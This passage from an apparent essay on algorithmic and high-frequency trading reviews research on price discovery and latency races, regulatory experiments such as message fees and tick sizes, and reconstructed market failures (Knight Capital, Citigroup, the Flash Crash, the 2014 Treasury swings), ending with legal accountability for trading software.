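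A later paper by Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, *Price Discovery without Trading* (2019), found that standing offers now contribute more to price discovery than orders that trade immediately, and that HFT firms post most of these offers. An earlier abstract, published by Imperial College London, put HFT firms' contribution to price discovery at 60 to 80 per cent. When news breaks, then, machines' orders cause most of the change in a share's price, and much of that change happens before a trade takes place.

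But an algorithm can spread only information that someone has found. Suppose an analyst spends weeks visiting a retailer's shops and concludes that sales are better than investors expect. Her fund starts buying shares in small orders, other firms' algorithms detect the pattern and raise their prices, and the fund earns less from her work. If this keeps happening, the fund will employ fewer analysts. The fund could instead add random trades to hide what it knows, a response economists have modelled, but this also keeps information out of the price.

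Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, looked for this effect in 54,879 quarterly observations of US shares. His measure compares what happens to a share when its company reports earnings with what happened in the preceding weeks:

jump ratio = return in the few days around the report ÷ return over the month up to and including those days

If a share gains 10 per cent over the month and 4 percentage points of that gain come around the report, the ratio is 0.4. If 7 points come around the report, the ratio is 0.7, and investors evidently knew less beforehand. Weller found that the information in prices before such reports fell by 9 to 13 per cent for each standard deviation increase in algorithmic trading (a standard deviation measures how far shares typically differ from the average).

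Weller used a share's earlier price to predict algorithmic activity, because he needed a source of variation unrelated to research. Otherwise, algorithms might just be more active in shares that nobody researches. US shares move in steps of one cent, called ticks, and a cent is a larger fraction of a $10 share's price than of a $100 share's. When the tick is relatively large, an algorithm must pay more to get ahead of another trader's offer, and constantly updating its own offer is less worthwhile. But low-priced and high-priced shares may differ in other ways, so a randomised experiment would be more convincing.

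In October 2016, at the direction of Congress, the SEC began an experiment with the tick, the minimum increment in which shares are priced. It raised the tick from one cent to five for the shares of 1,200 randomly chosen smaller companies and left it at one cent for about 1,400 others. Lee and Watts (2018), in *Tick Size Tolls*, found that algorithmic trading in the affected shares fell by about 11 per cent. In the days before earnings reports, people viewed more of these companies' filings on the SEC's website, and share prices anticipated the earnings better, so a smaller share of the price change came at the announcement. Once the reports were out, prices absorbed them as quickly as before. The larger tick also left more shares on offer at the best price, which may have made it easier to profit from research, so the fall in algorithmic trading may not explain the whole improvement.

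*High-Frequency Trading and Price Informativeness* (Gider, Schmickler and Westheide, 2021) compared 18 stock markets, 13 of which acquired HFT at different times, to measure how well share prices predicted companies' cash flows over the following one to five years. After HFT arrived, the predictions became worse by at least half a standard deviation at horizons of two years or more, and by about 0.71 standard deviations at five years. The effect was larger for big companies, where HFT firms are most active, and for young and fast-growing ones, which are hard to value. Mutual funds also moved closer to holding the whole market. Gider and colleagues concluded that the growth of exchange-traded funds couldn't explain this.

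Their starting dates are estimates based on sudden rises in cancelled orders or falls in the size of trades, and for London the two methods give dates two years apart. Countries also didn't adopt HFT at random. But the result fits the American evidence. Yan (2019), a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, also found that where algorithmic trading was heavier, companies' investment responded less to their share prices, and their operating performance later got worse. This is what one would expect if managers learn from share prices and those prices have become less informative.

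These studies make a fairly strong case that algorithms reduce the reward for human research, although the randomised part covers only companies worth $3 billion or less. This matters for what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment. Markets have always depended on people to find things out, and people have earned money by doing so without anyone having to give an order. If algorithms take part of that money, prices come to contain less human judgement even when every algorithm does exactly what its owner wants. This is the closest the market data come to the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, though Weller's estimate implies that most of the information remains in prices.

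### Six firms and a two-pound prize

In the model of the speed race, investors pay for the fast firms' equipment through the spread. Measuring how much they pay requires counting the races. Ordinary exchange data record the order that picked off a stale offer but not the orders that arrived too late, so researchers can't distinguish a race from any other trade.

Aquilina and colleagues solved the problem by using the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include failed attempts. When a firm tries to snipe an offer that has already gone, or to cancel one that a rival has just taken, the exchange notifies it that the attempt failed. A cluster of successes and failures at the same price within a tiny fraction of a second counts as a race. The data covered the 350 largest companies for nine weeks in autumn 2015. The records contained 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days, according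 to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from the US economics research organisation NBER.

| What Aquilina and colleagues measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in the average FTSE 100 share | 537, or about one a minute |
| Winner's most common lead over the first loser | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume that takes place in races | 22% |
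| The same share, counting races of up to 3 thousandths of a second | 44% |
| Average value of a race | About £2, or slightly more than half a tick |
| Races won by the top three firms, and by the top six | 55% and 82% |
| Races lost by the top three firms, and by the top six | 66% and 87% |
| Race profits as a share of all other trading | 0.53 basis points |

A lead of five millionths of a second is so short that chance can affect who wins. In about 4 per cent of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's but was processed first because of small irregularities in the exchange's computers. In about a fifth of races, the winner was losing money a second later.

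Each race is worth only about £2, but 537 races a day add up to about £1,100 for each company's shares. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that race losses made up about a third of the spread that investors paid. A market design that ended the races would lower investors' trading costs by 17 per cent (the 0.53 basis points divided by an average half-spread of just over three). If the rest of the world resembles London, the races cost about $5 billion a year in shares alone. For the nurse's pension scheme, 0.53 basis points on a €4 million purchase is about €212, roughly a tenth of what the one-cent drift in the price cost it.

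The fastest firms do only part of the market making. In London, the top six firms took about 80 per cent of the shares that changed hands in races but had posted only about 42 per cent of the offers that others took. Everyone else took 20 per cent and had posted 58 per cent. Much of the money therefore passed from slower participants to the fastest ones, mostly to four of the top six. A slow firm can lose every race and still survive as a market maker, because it covers its losses with the spread, which also comes from investors.

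It's less clear how the profits of HFT as a whole divide among firms. The six leading London firms lost an even larger share of races than they won, which means that they were usually racing each other, and race counts don't include firms' costs. Aquilina and colleagues cite a study of Swedish data in which faster HFT firms earned significantly more than slower ones. For the United States, Brogaard and colleagues roughly estimated that the 26 firms in their data took in about $5 billion a year from trading shares in 2008 and 2009, or almost $200 million each on average. (The estimate for races worldwide is the same size, but this one covers all the firms' share trading in one country.) One large HFT firm, Getco, had revenue of nearly $1 billion a year from all its US markets and spent about two thirds of it on costs. Its revenue later declined, perhaps because competition had increased or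 just because markets had become calmer.

The evidence on who receives the gains fits the tool reading fairly well. The money goes to people who own firms, and savers also pay less to trade than they did under the specialists. But savers don't get the further saving that a better market design would bring them. When small losses are spread over millions of people and the proceeds go to a handful of firms, the political contest tends to be uneven, because only the firms have much reason to hire lobbyists. Aquilina and colleagues quote the head of an HFT lobby group, who in 2016 called widespread sniping "a myth".

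They could test that claim only because British law lets the financial regulator demand an exchange's records. Even with that access, the first version of their study appeared in January 2020, more than four years after the races. Trading technology has since become faster, and by 2021 there were reports of satellite links built for trading between continents. So the London numbers describe the race in 2015, and its cost today could be higher or lower.

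### Rules that slowed the machines

On 1 April 2012, Canada's regulator, IIROC, began charging firms in proportion to the messages they sent. The charge hardly affects an investor who sends an order and waits, but it is expensive for a firm that cancels most of what it sends. Flanagan (2013), in *HFT Impact Assessed*, reported the regulator's finding that 11 per cent of traders sent 94 per cent of all order messages while doing 22 per cent of the trading.

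Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, found that the number of trades, quotes and cancellations quickly dropped by 30 per cent and that spreads across the market rose by 9 per cent. Institutions paid more when they traded immediately, while private investors paid about the same as before. Both groups lost more to better-informed traders on their standing offers. The result for private investors isn't very secure, because Brogaard and colleagues report that an earlier version of the same research found that private investors' costs had risen as well.

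Korajczyk and Murphy, in *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019), measured the same event and found that HFT firms' messages fell by about 20 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with a 30 per cent fall in total messages. If the traders who sent 94 per cent of messages cut back by a fifth and everybody else stopped, the total would fall by only 25 per cent. The two teams must have used different periods, shares or definitions of HFT, but both found a large response to a modest change in fees.

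Another trading cost is how far the price moves against a large order before the last piece is done. According to Gider and colleagues' summary of Korajczyk and Murphy's work, high-frequency trading (HFT) makes large trades by well-informed investors more expensive. A fee that discourages HFT can therefore raise the cost of small orders while lowering the cost of large ones, and whether it benefits savers depends on whether their money is traded in small or large orders.

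The American tick experiment more clearly raised trading costs. Spreads in the affected shares widened by about 24 basis points, or roughly $12 on a $10,000 purchase if the buyer pays half the spread, and trading volume fell by about 18 per cent. Most of this probably has little to do with the loss of algorithms, since a share that used to trade with a spread of one or two cents cannot do so when the smallest price step is five cents. The extra shares on offer at each price also partly offset the wider spread, and Lee and Watts regard the overall effect on liquidity as ambiguous. The experiment, which ended in October 2018 after two years, showed that a legislature can order a randomised test on machine traders and measure the results, which is more control than most governments have over most technologies.

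Taxes can keep HFT out of a market altogether. Gider and colleagues used Hong Kong and South Korea as markets without HFT, because both tax every share transaction, including positions that a trader opens and closes on the same day. A tax of 0.1 per cent on a €20 share would be two cents, four times what the market maker in the earlier example earned. Singapore kept HFT away with high exchange fees, and mainland China did so by banning investors from selling a share on the day they bought it.

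France in 2012 and Italy in 2013 introduced taxes that were gentler on the fastest traders than those in Hong Kong and Korea. The main taxes apply to an investor's net purchases at the end of the day, so a firm that sells everything it buys before the close owes nothing. Both countries added a separate charge on orders that traders cancel very quickly, though the French one reached only firms operating in France. Legislators could have taxed automated trading more fully, but they drafted the taxes to fall mainly on investors.

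All these measures made fast trading more or less expensive. Taiwan instead changed how orders are matched, in a way that favours speed. Its stock exchange had matched orders in batches about every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it moved all shares to continuous trading between the opening and closing auctions. *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022), by Citadel Securities, itself a market maker, compared Taiwan with Hong Kong before and after the change. It found that continuous trading brought more volume and liquidity, narrower spreads, steadier prices and better price discovery. Other evidence on the switch supports the opposite view, that continuous trading exposes market makers to more sniping and that they pass the cost on to investors.

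There is reason to be careful with the favourable result, partly because Citadel Securities makes money from continuous trading. The switch also came at the height of the pandemic's first shock, on the day New York closed its floor, when spreads everywhere were far from normal. Hong Kong is a useful comparison only if the pandemic affected both markets in the same way, and its transaction tax already made it an unusual market for fast traders. Taiwan's old auctions are also limited evidence about the tenth-of-a-second auctions that Budish and colleagues proposed, since an investor waiting fifty times as long bears more risk that the price will move.

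Authorities have changed how much machines trade through fees, tick sizes, taxes and matching rules, but it is harder for them to remove only the harmful trading. A message fee raises the cost of cancelling a stale offer as well as the cost of sniping it, and a tax on every trade drives out market makers along with snipers. Some exchanges have proposed "speed bumps", which briefly delay certain orders so that market makers have time to reprice. Regulators have had to rule on several of these, including proposals from the US exchange IEX in 2015 and the London Metal Exchange in 2019. Aquilina and colleagues observe that regulators around the world have investigated high-frequency trading without broadly agreeing on whether it needs new rules, or which rules it needs.

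## What reconstructed market failures show

Part of the disagreement over rules for fast trading is about rare market breakdowns. These can last only a few minutes, and average spreads measured over months of ordinary trading don't show what happens in them. After four such episodes, officials obtained records from the firms and exchanges involved and worked out the order of events, sometimes to the second. Two followed mistakes by single firms, Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022. The other two, the Flash Crash of 2010 and 15 minutes of sharp price swings in US government bonds in 2014, involved many firms and have no agreed cause.

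### Mistakes inside one firm

Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split customers' parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg.

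In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a NYSE programme aimed at small investors' orders. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers, and no colleague checked the work. Knight had no written procedure that required a check, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case. (Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.)

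At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending Knight staff e-mails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight hadn't designed the e-mails as alerts and nobody acted on them. When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the orders switched on Power Peg, which no longer counted the shares it had traded and so kept trading long after it had filled each customer's order. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but the router never received this information.

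Senior staff noticed at the open that a large position was building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to the router or displayed on the monitoring screen. While technicians searched for the fault, the router kept trading. During the search they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on Power Peg there too. Knight needed about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or almost 1,500 trades a second. Some traders on the other side got better prices than they otherwise would have, and some got worse. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight did over half the trading.

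Knight lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute, and merged with the HFT firm Getco the following July. The technician's slip was the last of several human decisions behind the loss. Ten months earlier, one of Knight's desks had mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system but did not consider broadly whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

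Citigroup's London desk had many more automatic checks. On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, one of its traders set out to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge for a client's trade. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, gives the sequence in London time:

- **08:54.** A tool that could have built the list of shares is out of service, so the trader enters the order directly. He or she types 58 million into the box for units of a share index, and not the box for dollars. One unit costs about $7,684, so the order is now for $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.
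- The trader checks the total. A price feed is down, so the system uses −1 as the price and displays −58 million, the figure the trader expects for a sale.
- **08:56.** A pop-up lists 711 warnings and displays the first 18. The trader overrides every warning that the system allows a trader to override. Stricter limits remove $248 billion of orders. A final box gives the remaining total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicks "OK".
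- **08:56:40.** A VWAP algorithm starts to sell. Within five minutes an index of European shares outside Britain is down just over 4 per cent.
- **09:07.** The trader looks at a separate risk screen, expecting a positive position of about $1.1 billion, and finds a negative one of $800 million that is growing quickly.
- **09:10:30.** After several attempts, the trader cancels the order. The algorithm has sold $1.4 billion of shares.
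- **09:31.** A monitoring team e-mails colleagues about the order, 20 minutes after its cancellation. It gets no reply and tries again four hours later.

Fortune (2022) reported that Sweden's main index fell by 7.9 per cent. Both British regulators write that Citigroup's sales "coincided" with the falls, a word that leaves open whether the sales caused them. Other traders, human and automated, probably added to the first drop by selling or withdrawing their offers.

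The team that normally watched this desk's orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While prices fell, the covering desk phoned other trading desks, read the newswires and answered clients' questions about the fall. It didn't connect the fall with Citigroup until a senior manager told it, after the trader had cancelled the order. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, likewise credits the trader with finding the error.

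Software did better than the human monitors. Automatic blocks and suspensions stopped orders worth $418 billion, or 94 per cent of the total entered by mistake. But people had chosen the thresholds for these controls. Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had had a limit on the total value of a basket that would have cancelled the whole order, but nobody had added it in London. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff loosened another limit so that the algorithm would stop selling a share only after its price moved 15 per cent, instead of 5 per cent, and they never reviewed the change. The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades and paid the two regulators £61.6 million in fines.

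### Failures among many firms

Share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 when, at 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (S&P 500 futures traded on the CME), worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge against a further fall. In their joint report, SEC and CFTC staff put much of the blame on the algorithm the company chose, which was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas a sale of similar size earlier that year, handled partly by people, had taken the company more than five hours.

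Tying sales to volume is reasonable if high volume means that many investors want to buy. But suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the algorithm sells 900 in the next. HFT firms buy them but don't want to keep them, so they trade them among themselves until volume reaches 30,000 contracts a minute. The algorithm then sells 2,700, although no investor has decided to buy more.

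According to the staff report, the E-mini's price fell fastest from about 2:41. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, HFT firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. At 2:45:28, CME's software automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back when trading resumed, and the price began to recover.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems had shut off automatically because prices were moving strangely, and some orders could be filled only at placeholder quotes that no one had expected to use. Shares in a few well-known companies traded for a cent. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40 p.m.

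*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010) sorted more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini that day into six groups, including HFT firms and large buyers and sellers. The final version, published in 2017 by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that the HFT firms' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. They bought and soon sold again, as on the three days before, and this wasn't enough to absorb such a large and rapid sale. The fund company's algorithm did what it had been told to do, and as far as the evidence goes, the crash happened without any program malfunctioning.

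Some people disputed the staff's account. Duffy (2010), CME's executive chairman, told the US Senate that CME's markets had functioned properly. About 1.6 million E-minis changed hands between 2 and 3 p.m., so the fund company's entire order was less than 5 per cent of that hour's volume. The company, which news reports identified as Waddell & Reed, replied that markets normally absorb trades of that size easily, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Euromoney's *Securities trading* also reported that some people in the business doubted the staff's explanation. But the comparison with hourly volume is less informative than it seems, because firms passing contracts among themselves inflated that volume, so it doesn't measure how much investors were willing to buy.

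Almost five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) named another suspected contributor, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London. It charged him with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. He had paid to have an ordinary trading program changed to post very large offers to sell, always a few steps above the best price. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling pressure, but the offers moved away before anyone could accept them.

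On 6 May, Sarao ran the program without a break from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. New York time, according to the CFTC's 2015 complaint. His offers reached 3,600 contracts, 20 to 30 per cent of the sell side of the order book, and he or his program changed them more than 19,000 times. By the time he cancelled them, they were almost as large as the whole buy side. The complaint links his orders to a 3.6 per cent fall in price over those hours.

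He is unlikely to have been the main cause. He switched the program off at 2:40, just before the steepest fall, though he kept placing and cancelling other large orders by hand until about 2:45. He had also used the program for more than three hours on 4 May, when he was the fifth-largest trader in the contract, and on more than 400 days in all, without a Flash Crash on any of the other days. More plausibly, he helped thin out an order book that the fund company's sale then overwhelmed.

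The CFTC alleged only that Sarao contributed to the conditions behind the crash. Terrence Hendershott, one of the economists behind the autoquote study, supported that allegation in a court declaration (Lofchie, *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*). Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and he admitted the complaint's allegations in a settlement announced by the CFTC (2016). His admission establishes what he did, but it can't show how much of the market's fall he caused.

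The events of 15 October 2014 are even harder to explain. They took place in the market for US Treasury securities, which many consider the world's safest and most easily traded investment. A bond's yield falls when its price rises. At 8:30 a.m. the US government published slightly disappointing retail sales figures, and the yield on the ten-year note fell by 0.11 percentage points in 25 minutes. Judging by past reactions to such news, a fall of about 0.02 points would have been normal.

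An hour later, with no further news, the yield dropped from 2.02 per cent at 9:33:19 to 1.86 per cent at 9:39:39. By 9:44:35 it was back at 1.99 per cent. The price of the note rose about 1.4 per cent and lost most of that gain, all within about 11 minutes. The yield had moved further in a single day only three times since 1998, each time after a major policy announcement.

For the *Joint Staff Report* (2015), staff at the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC could rebuild the main electronic order books to the millisecond, see which firm stood behind each order, and compare the day with 16 others. They didn't have data on dealers' private trades with customers or on some related contracts. They ruled out an unusually large order or change in anyone's position as the cause of the jump.

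The staff found instead that many firms had become cautious at the same time. Banks widened their spreads and for a time offered few or no Treasury notes for sale. Automated firms kept their spreads narrow but offered smaller quantities. The amount of the ten-year note on offer fell to about a fifth of its usual level, while trading volume rose to between six and ten times the average. Automated firms did most of the buying that pushed the price up and most of the selling that brought it back down, and as a group they kept posting offers throughout. Just before the jump, a flood of cancelled orders slowed the futures exchange's computers. In a noticeable share of the trading, the buyer and seller were the same firm. The staff couldn't say whether the cancellations or this self-trading had anything to do with the jump.

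No one has found a human decision that caused the move. Investors had spent two weeks abandoning bets on higher interest rates, which may explain why the market was nervous but not why the yield plunged at 9:33 and reversed at 9:39. Nobody stopped the move. The market for the notes themselves had no circuit breakers, the automatic rules that halt trading after an extreme price move, and the trading platforms cancelled no trades. Some firms switched off their automated quotes and went back to trading by hand or telephone. This was sensible for each of them, but it presumably left even fewer orders in the order book.

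### Minutes to happen, months to explain

| Episode | How long it lasted | First account from officials or the firm | Detailed official account | Agreed cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | About 28 minutes | 12 days (preliminary) | 148 days | No |
| Knight, 2012 | About 45 minutes | 1 day | 441 days | Yes |
| US Treasuries, 2014 | About 11 minutes | 271 days | The same report, which its writers called preliminary | No |
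| Citigroup, 2022 | About 14 minutes | Same day | 746 days | Yes |

The 2010 dates come from *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010). The official dates alone are a bad measure of how hard an event was to understand. Citigroup's error took the longest to receive a detailed public account, yet it was the simplest of the four, and the bank admitted it the same evening. The regulators needed two years because they were building a case covering several years of the firm's controls. The staff who studied the Treasury market published sooner but found no single cause. *Just Released* (2015), on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, described a round trip in prices "without a clear cause". In 2020, Federal Reserve staff were still studying that day's trading, and Harkrader and Puglia's *Retrospective* (2020) examined what had happened to mortgage bonds.

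Limiting the damage depends more on whether anyone can identify the source during the event. At Citigroup, one trader was able to identify it about ten minutes after the selling began. Knight's managers noticed a problem almost immediately, but their technicians misdiagnosed it and made it worse. In the 2010 and 2014 events, nobody is known to have understood what was happening before it ended.

Outsiders were no better at explaining the 2022 fall. According to Fortune, Reuters attributed it to a faulty calculation of a Nasdaq index, while the *Financial Times* blamed bungled trades. A fund manager deciding that morning whether to sell had no way to know that the fall was caused by a number entered in the wrong field.

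### Failures with an owner and failures without one

Much of this record supports the tool reading. Three of the four episodes involved an identifiable human choice or slip: an unchecked installation, a mistyped order, and an algorithm that ignored price. Investigators could name the firm responsible for each, and Knight and Citigroup bore the losses on their own trades. Prices recovered quickly, at least where many firms were involved. A saver whose fund didn't trade during those minutes lost almost nothing, and people didn't permanently lose control of a market in any of the episodes. Regulators wrote new rules after several of them.

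Cancelled trades are a weaker point in its favour. In 2010 the exchanges set a cut-off for cancelling trades that excluded an investor who had sold a share at half its earlier price. No trades were cancelled on the main Treasury platforms in 2014. After Citigroup's error, Nasdaq saw no reason to cancel any, according to ForexLive (2022), so people who had sold in alarm at the bottom bore the loss.

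Finding a human error at the start also doesn't show that humans were in control afterwards. People have always mistyped numbers and skipped checks, but a dealer telephoning brokers to sell $444 billion of shares would probably have been stopped on the first call. At Knight, software turned 212 routine orders into millions of trades before anyone understood what it was doing. The SEC wrote in its order that, without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event.

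Supporters of the early-case reading can point out that during these events, technicians were removing the wrong code and a monitoring desk was reading the news to find out what its own bank had done. But unexplained crashes are older than trading software. In May 1962, when people still handled every order on the New York Stock Exchange, share prices plunged and recovered within a few days, and a lengthy SEC study could not isolate the causes. A disputed cause therefore does not by itself show that machines have taken a market beyond human understanding. Unlike the 1962 crash, the events of 2010 and 2014 were over in minutes, which left no time for anyone to form even a rough idea of the problem and act on it.

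The case for reading these failures as early examples of disempowerment is most convincing where no single firm owned the system that failed. Knight and Citigroup each owned the faulty system, so they had its records, the authority to shut it down, and a strong reason to find the fault. In the Flash Crash and the Treasury episode, the damage came from the way programs at many firms responded to each other, and no firm could see all of that activity or stop it. The fund company could have cancelled its sale at 2:44 p.m., but it couldn't know that other firms' trading was inflating the volume its algorithm was following. Better controls at each firm would make another failure like Knight's less likely, but might do little to prevent a crash in which every program works as intended.

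Trading halts are the main defence against that kind of failure, because they work even when nobody knows the cause. The best example is the five-second pause of 2010. People at CME had written the rule in advance, software applied it faster than a person could have, and the break gave buyers time to return. But a pause protects only the market that has it. The E-mini was already recovering while individual shares were still collapsing elsewhere, and Duffy called for consistent rules across markets in his testimony. Also, only a large price move triggers a halt, so it may not stop a firm from losing millions by trading at fairly normal prices, as Knight did in most of its 154 stocks.

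### Has AI caused one yet?

As far as the official accounts show, the software in all four episodes followed rules that people had written. More recent shocks don't clearly involve AI either. On 7 April 2025, US share prices jumped and fell back within minutes after a false report that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. Programs that read headlines may well have joined the buying, but that is a guess, since there are no records of who bought first to check it against.

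A closer parallel came on 10 October 2025, when Trump threatened new tariffs on China and crypto exchanges closed about $19 billion of bets that customers had made with borrowed money, all within a day. An exchange's software sells a borrower's holdings once their value falls below a set level. Those sales lower the price, which pushes other borrowers' holdings below the level and triggers more sales. Such a chain reaction needs only a simple rule applied to many accounts, and AI has no documented role in this one.

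AI's role in a market failure could also be hard to detect. Investigators of the 2010 and 2014 events identified traders by account or firm, so they knew who had sent an order but not whether a person had written the strategy behind it or a program had learned it.

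## Who answers in law for what an algorithm does

For most legal purposes, it is enough to know which firm sent an order. Software can't hold a licence, pay a fine or go to prison, so regulators pursue the firm that runs it and sometimes the people in charge. The rules and the enforcement record show that a firm almost always answers for its own software, but a named person does so much less often. Supporters of the tool reading rely on this liability to argue that a human is always responsible for what the machine does, which is a broader claim than the evidence supports. If many firms' programs cause harm together and none of the firms breaks a rule, there may be nobody to hold liable.

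### Rules for firms and for the people who run them

The main US rule is the SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) of November 2010. Until then, some brokers let clients send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. A broker must now check every order automatically before it goes out. The checks must block orders that would take a client or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

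Knight Capital, the first firm the SEC punished under the rule, paid a $12 million penalty, about a fortieth of what it had lost on the trades. The SEC also found fault with the chief executive's certificate but brought the case only against the company. Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million in 2016 because some of its limits were too loose to stop anything. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill's limit would have allowed a single order for 5 million shares, roughly three months' trading.

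In the European Union, Article 17 of MiFID II, the main law on securities markets, has applied since January 2018. A firm must tell its regulator that it trades by algorithm, and the regulator can demand a description of its strategies, limits and tests. HFT firms must also keep a time-ordered record of every order, including the ones they cancel. A technical standard called RTS 6 adds the detail:

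- Someone designated by senior management must approve each algorithm, and each substantial update, before it goes live.
- The firm must test the algorithm away from the live market and make sure that it does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading.
- The firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, and to trace each order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client.
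- Staff must monitor trading as it happens, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of a problem.
- Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work.

These rules don't require a human to approve individual orders. Britain kept the rules when it left the EU, so they covered Citigroup's London desk in 2022, where staff received alerts but missed the error. Regulators can require fast alerts much more easily than they can require busy people to understand them.

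Other rules apply to individuals. Since January 2017, FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, has required the people primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing a share-trading algorithm to register as securities traders and pass the traders' exam. Those who supervise the work from day to day must register too. A junior programmer who codes someone else's design doesn't have to. Until an SEC rule change took effect in September 2024, many firms that traded only their own money, including some HFT firms, did not have to join FINRA.

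Britain's senior managers regime started with banks in 2016 and has covered most financial firms since 2019. Regulators approve the most senior managers, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule, a regulator can fine the manager in charge of that area, but only if it shows that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. People who approve or oversee trading algorithms belong to a lower tier, and their firm must certify every year that they are fit for the job.

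This regime can hold a manager responsible for the failure of software he didn't write. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers couldn't use them. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not properly supervising the outsourced work. Such cases are rare. After Citigroup's error, the two regulators announced fines only against the firm.

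### Seeing the orders

Regulators can't hold a firm responsible until they identify it. After the Flash Crash of 2010, SEC and CFTC staff had to piece together records that exchanges and brokers had kept in different formats. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build a consolidated audit trail, a single database that follows every order in US shares and listed options from the customer to its execution or cancellation. The exchanges and FINRA missed their first deadline in 2017 and replaced their contractor in 2019. Brokers began reporting in 2020.

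The SEC originally proposed real-time reporting, but the final rule requires firms to report by 8 a.m. on the next trading day, so the database can help officials explain a crash but not stop one. A broker's clock can legally be off by up to 50 milliseconds, which is 5,000 to 10,000 times the winner's usual lead in the London races that Aquilina and colleagues timed. Exchanges' clocks must be much more accurate, but their permitted error is still at least ten times that lead. As a result, the order of events is clear within one exchange, but investigators may not be able to tell which firm moved first across several.

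The audit trail also leaves out futures, so it would have included the share trades of 6 May 2010 but not the E-mini futures trades, where prices fell first. US Treasury securities have a separate reporting system.

Some brokers have opposed the database because of its cost, and other people because they don't want the government to hold a record of every investor's trades. In February 2025 the SEC let firms stop reporting individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth. That July a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's plan for funding the system. Regulators therefore need continuing political and legal support, as well as technology, to see what happens in the market.

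In the EU, firms' transaction reports must identify the person or algorithm responsible for each investment decision. An algorithm can therefore appear in the official record as the decision-maker, although the firm is still liable for the decision.

### The fight over source code

An order record shows what a program did, but an investigator may need the program itself to find out why. The CFTC tried to guarantee access to it in its proposed Regulation AT, published in late 2015. The rule would have required algorithmic traders on US futures exchanges to test and monitor their systems and set limits on their orders. Firms that traded for themselves through a direct connection would have had to register. Each firm covered would also have had to keep a repository of its source code, which the CFTC and the Justice Department could inspect on request, like other business records.

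Trading firms' strongest objection was to the repository. Their code was often the most valuable thing they owned, and hackers had recently stolen millions of personnel files from the US government. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a CFTC commissioner, sided with the firms and argued that the CFTC should have to issue a subpoena, which a firm can challenge in court before it hands anything over. Supporters of the proposal replied that a firm could alter its program the day after a disruption, so investigators needed to know that the original still existed. The CFTC could already subpoena code, so the dispute was over whether it could get code faster and without a chance for a court to intervene.

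In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise under which its staff would need either a subpoena or a "special call" approved by a vote of the commissioners. It also added a trading-volume threshold that it estimated would cut the number of firms covered from about 420 to about 120. Giancarlo voted against this version as well, because a special call still avoided the subpoena process. He took over as head of the CFTC two months later and never brought the rule to a final vote. The CFTC withdrew it in June 2020.

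Later that year the CFTC adopted three principles instead. Futures exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, must apply limits to orders before executing them, and must report significant disruptions. The principles bind the exchanges and don't require trading firms to register or to keep their code for inspection.

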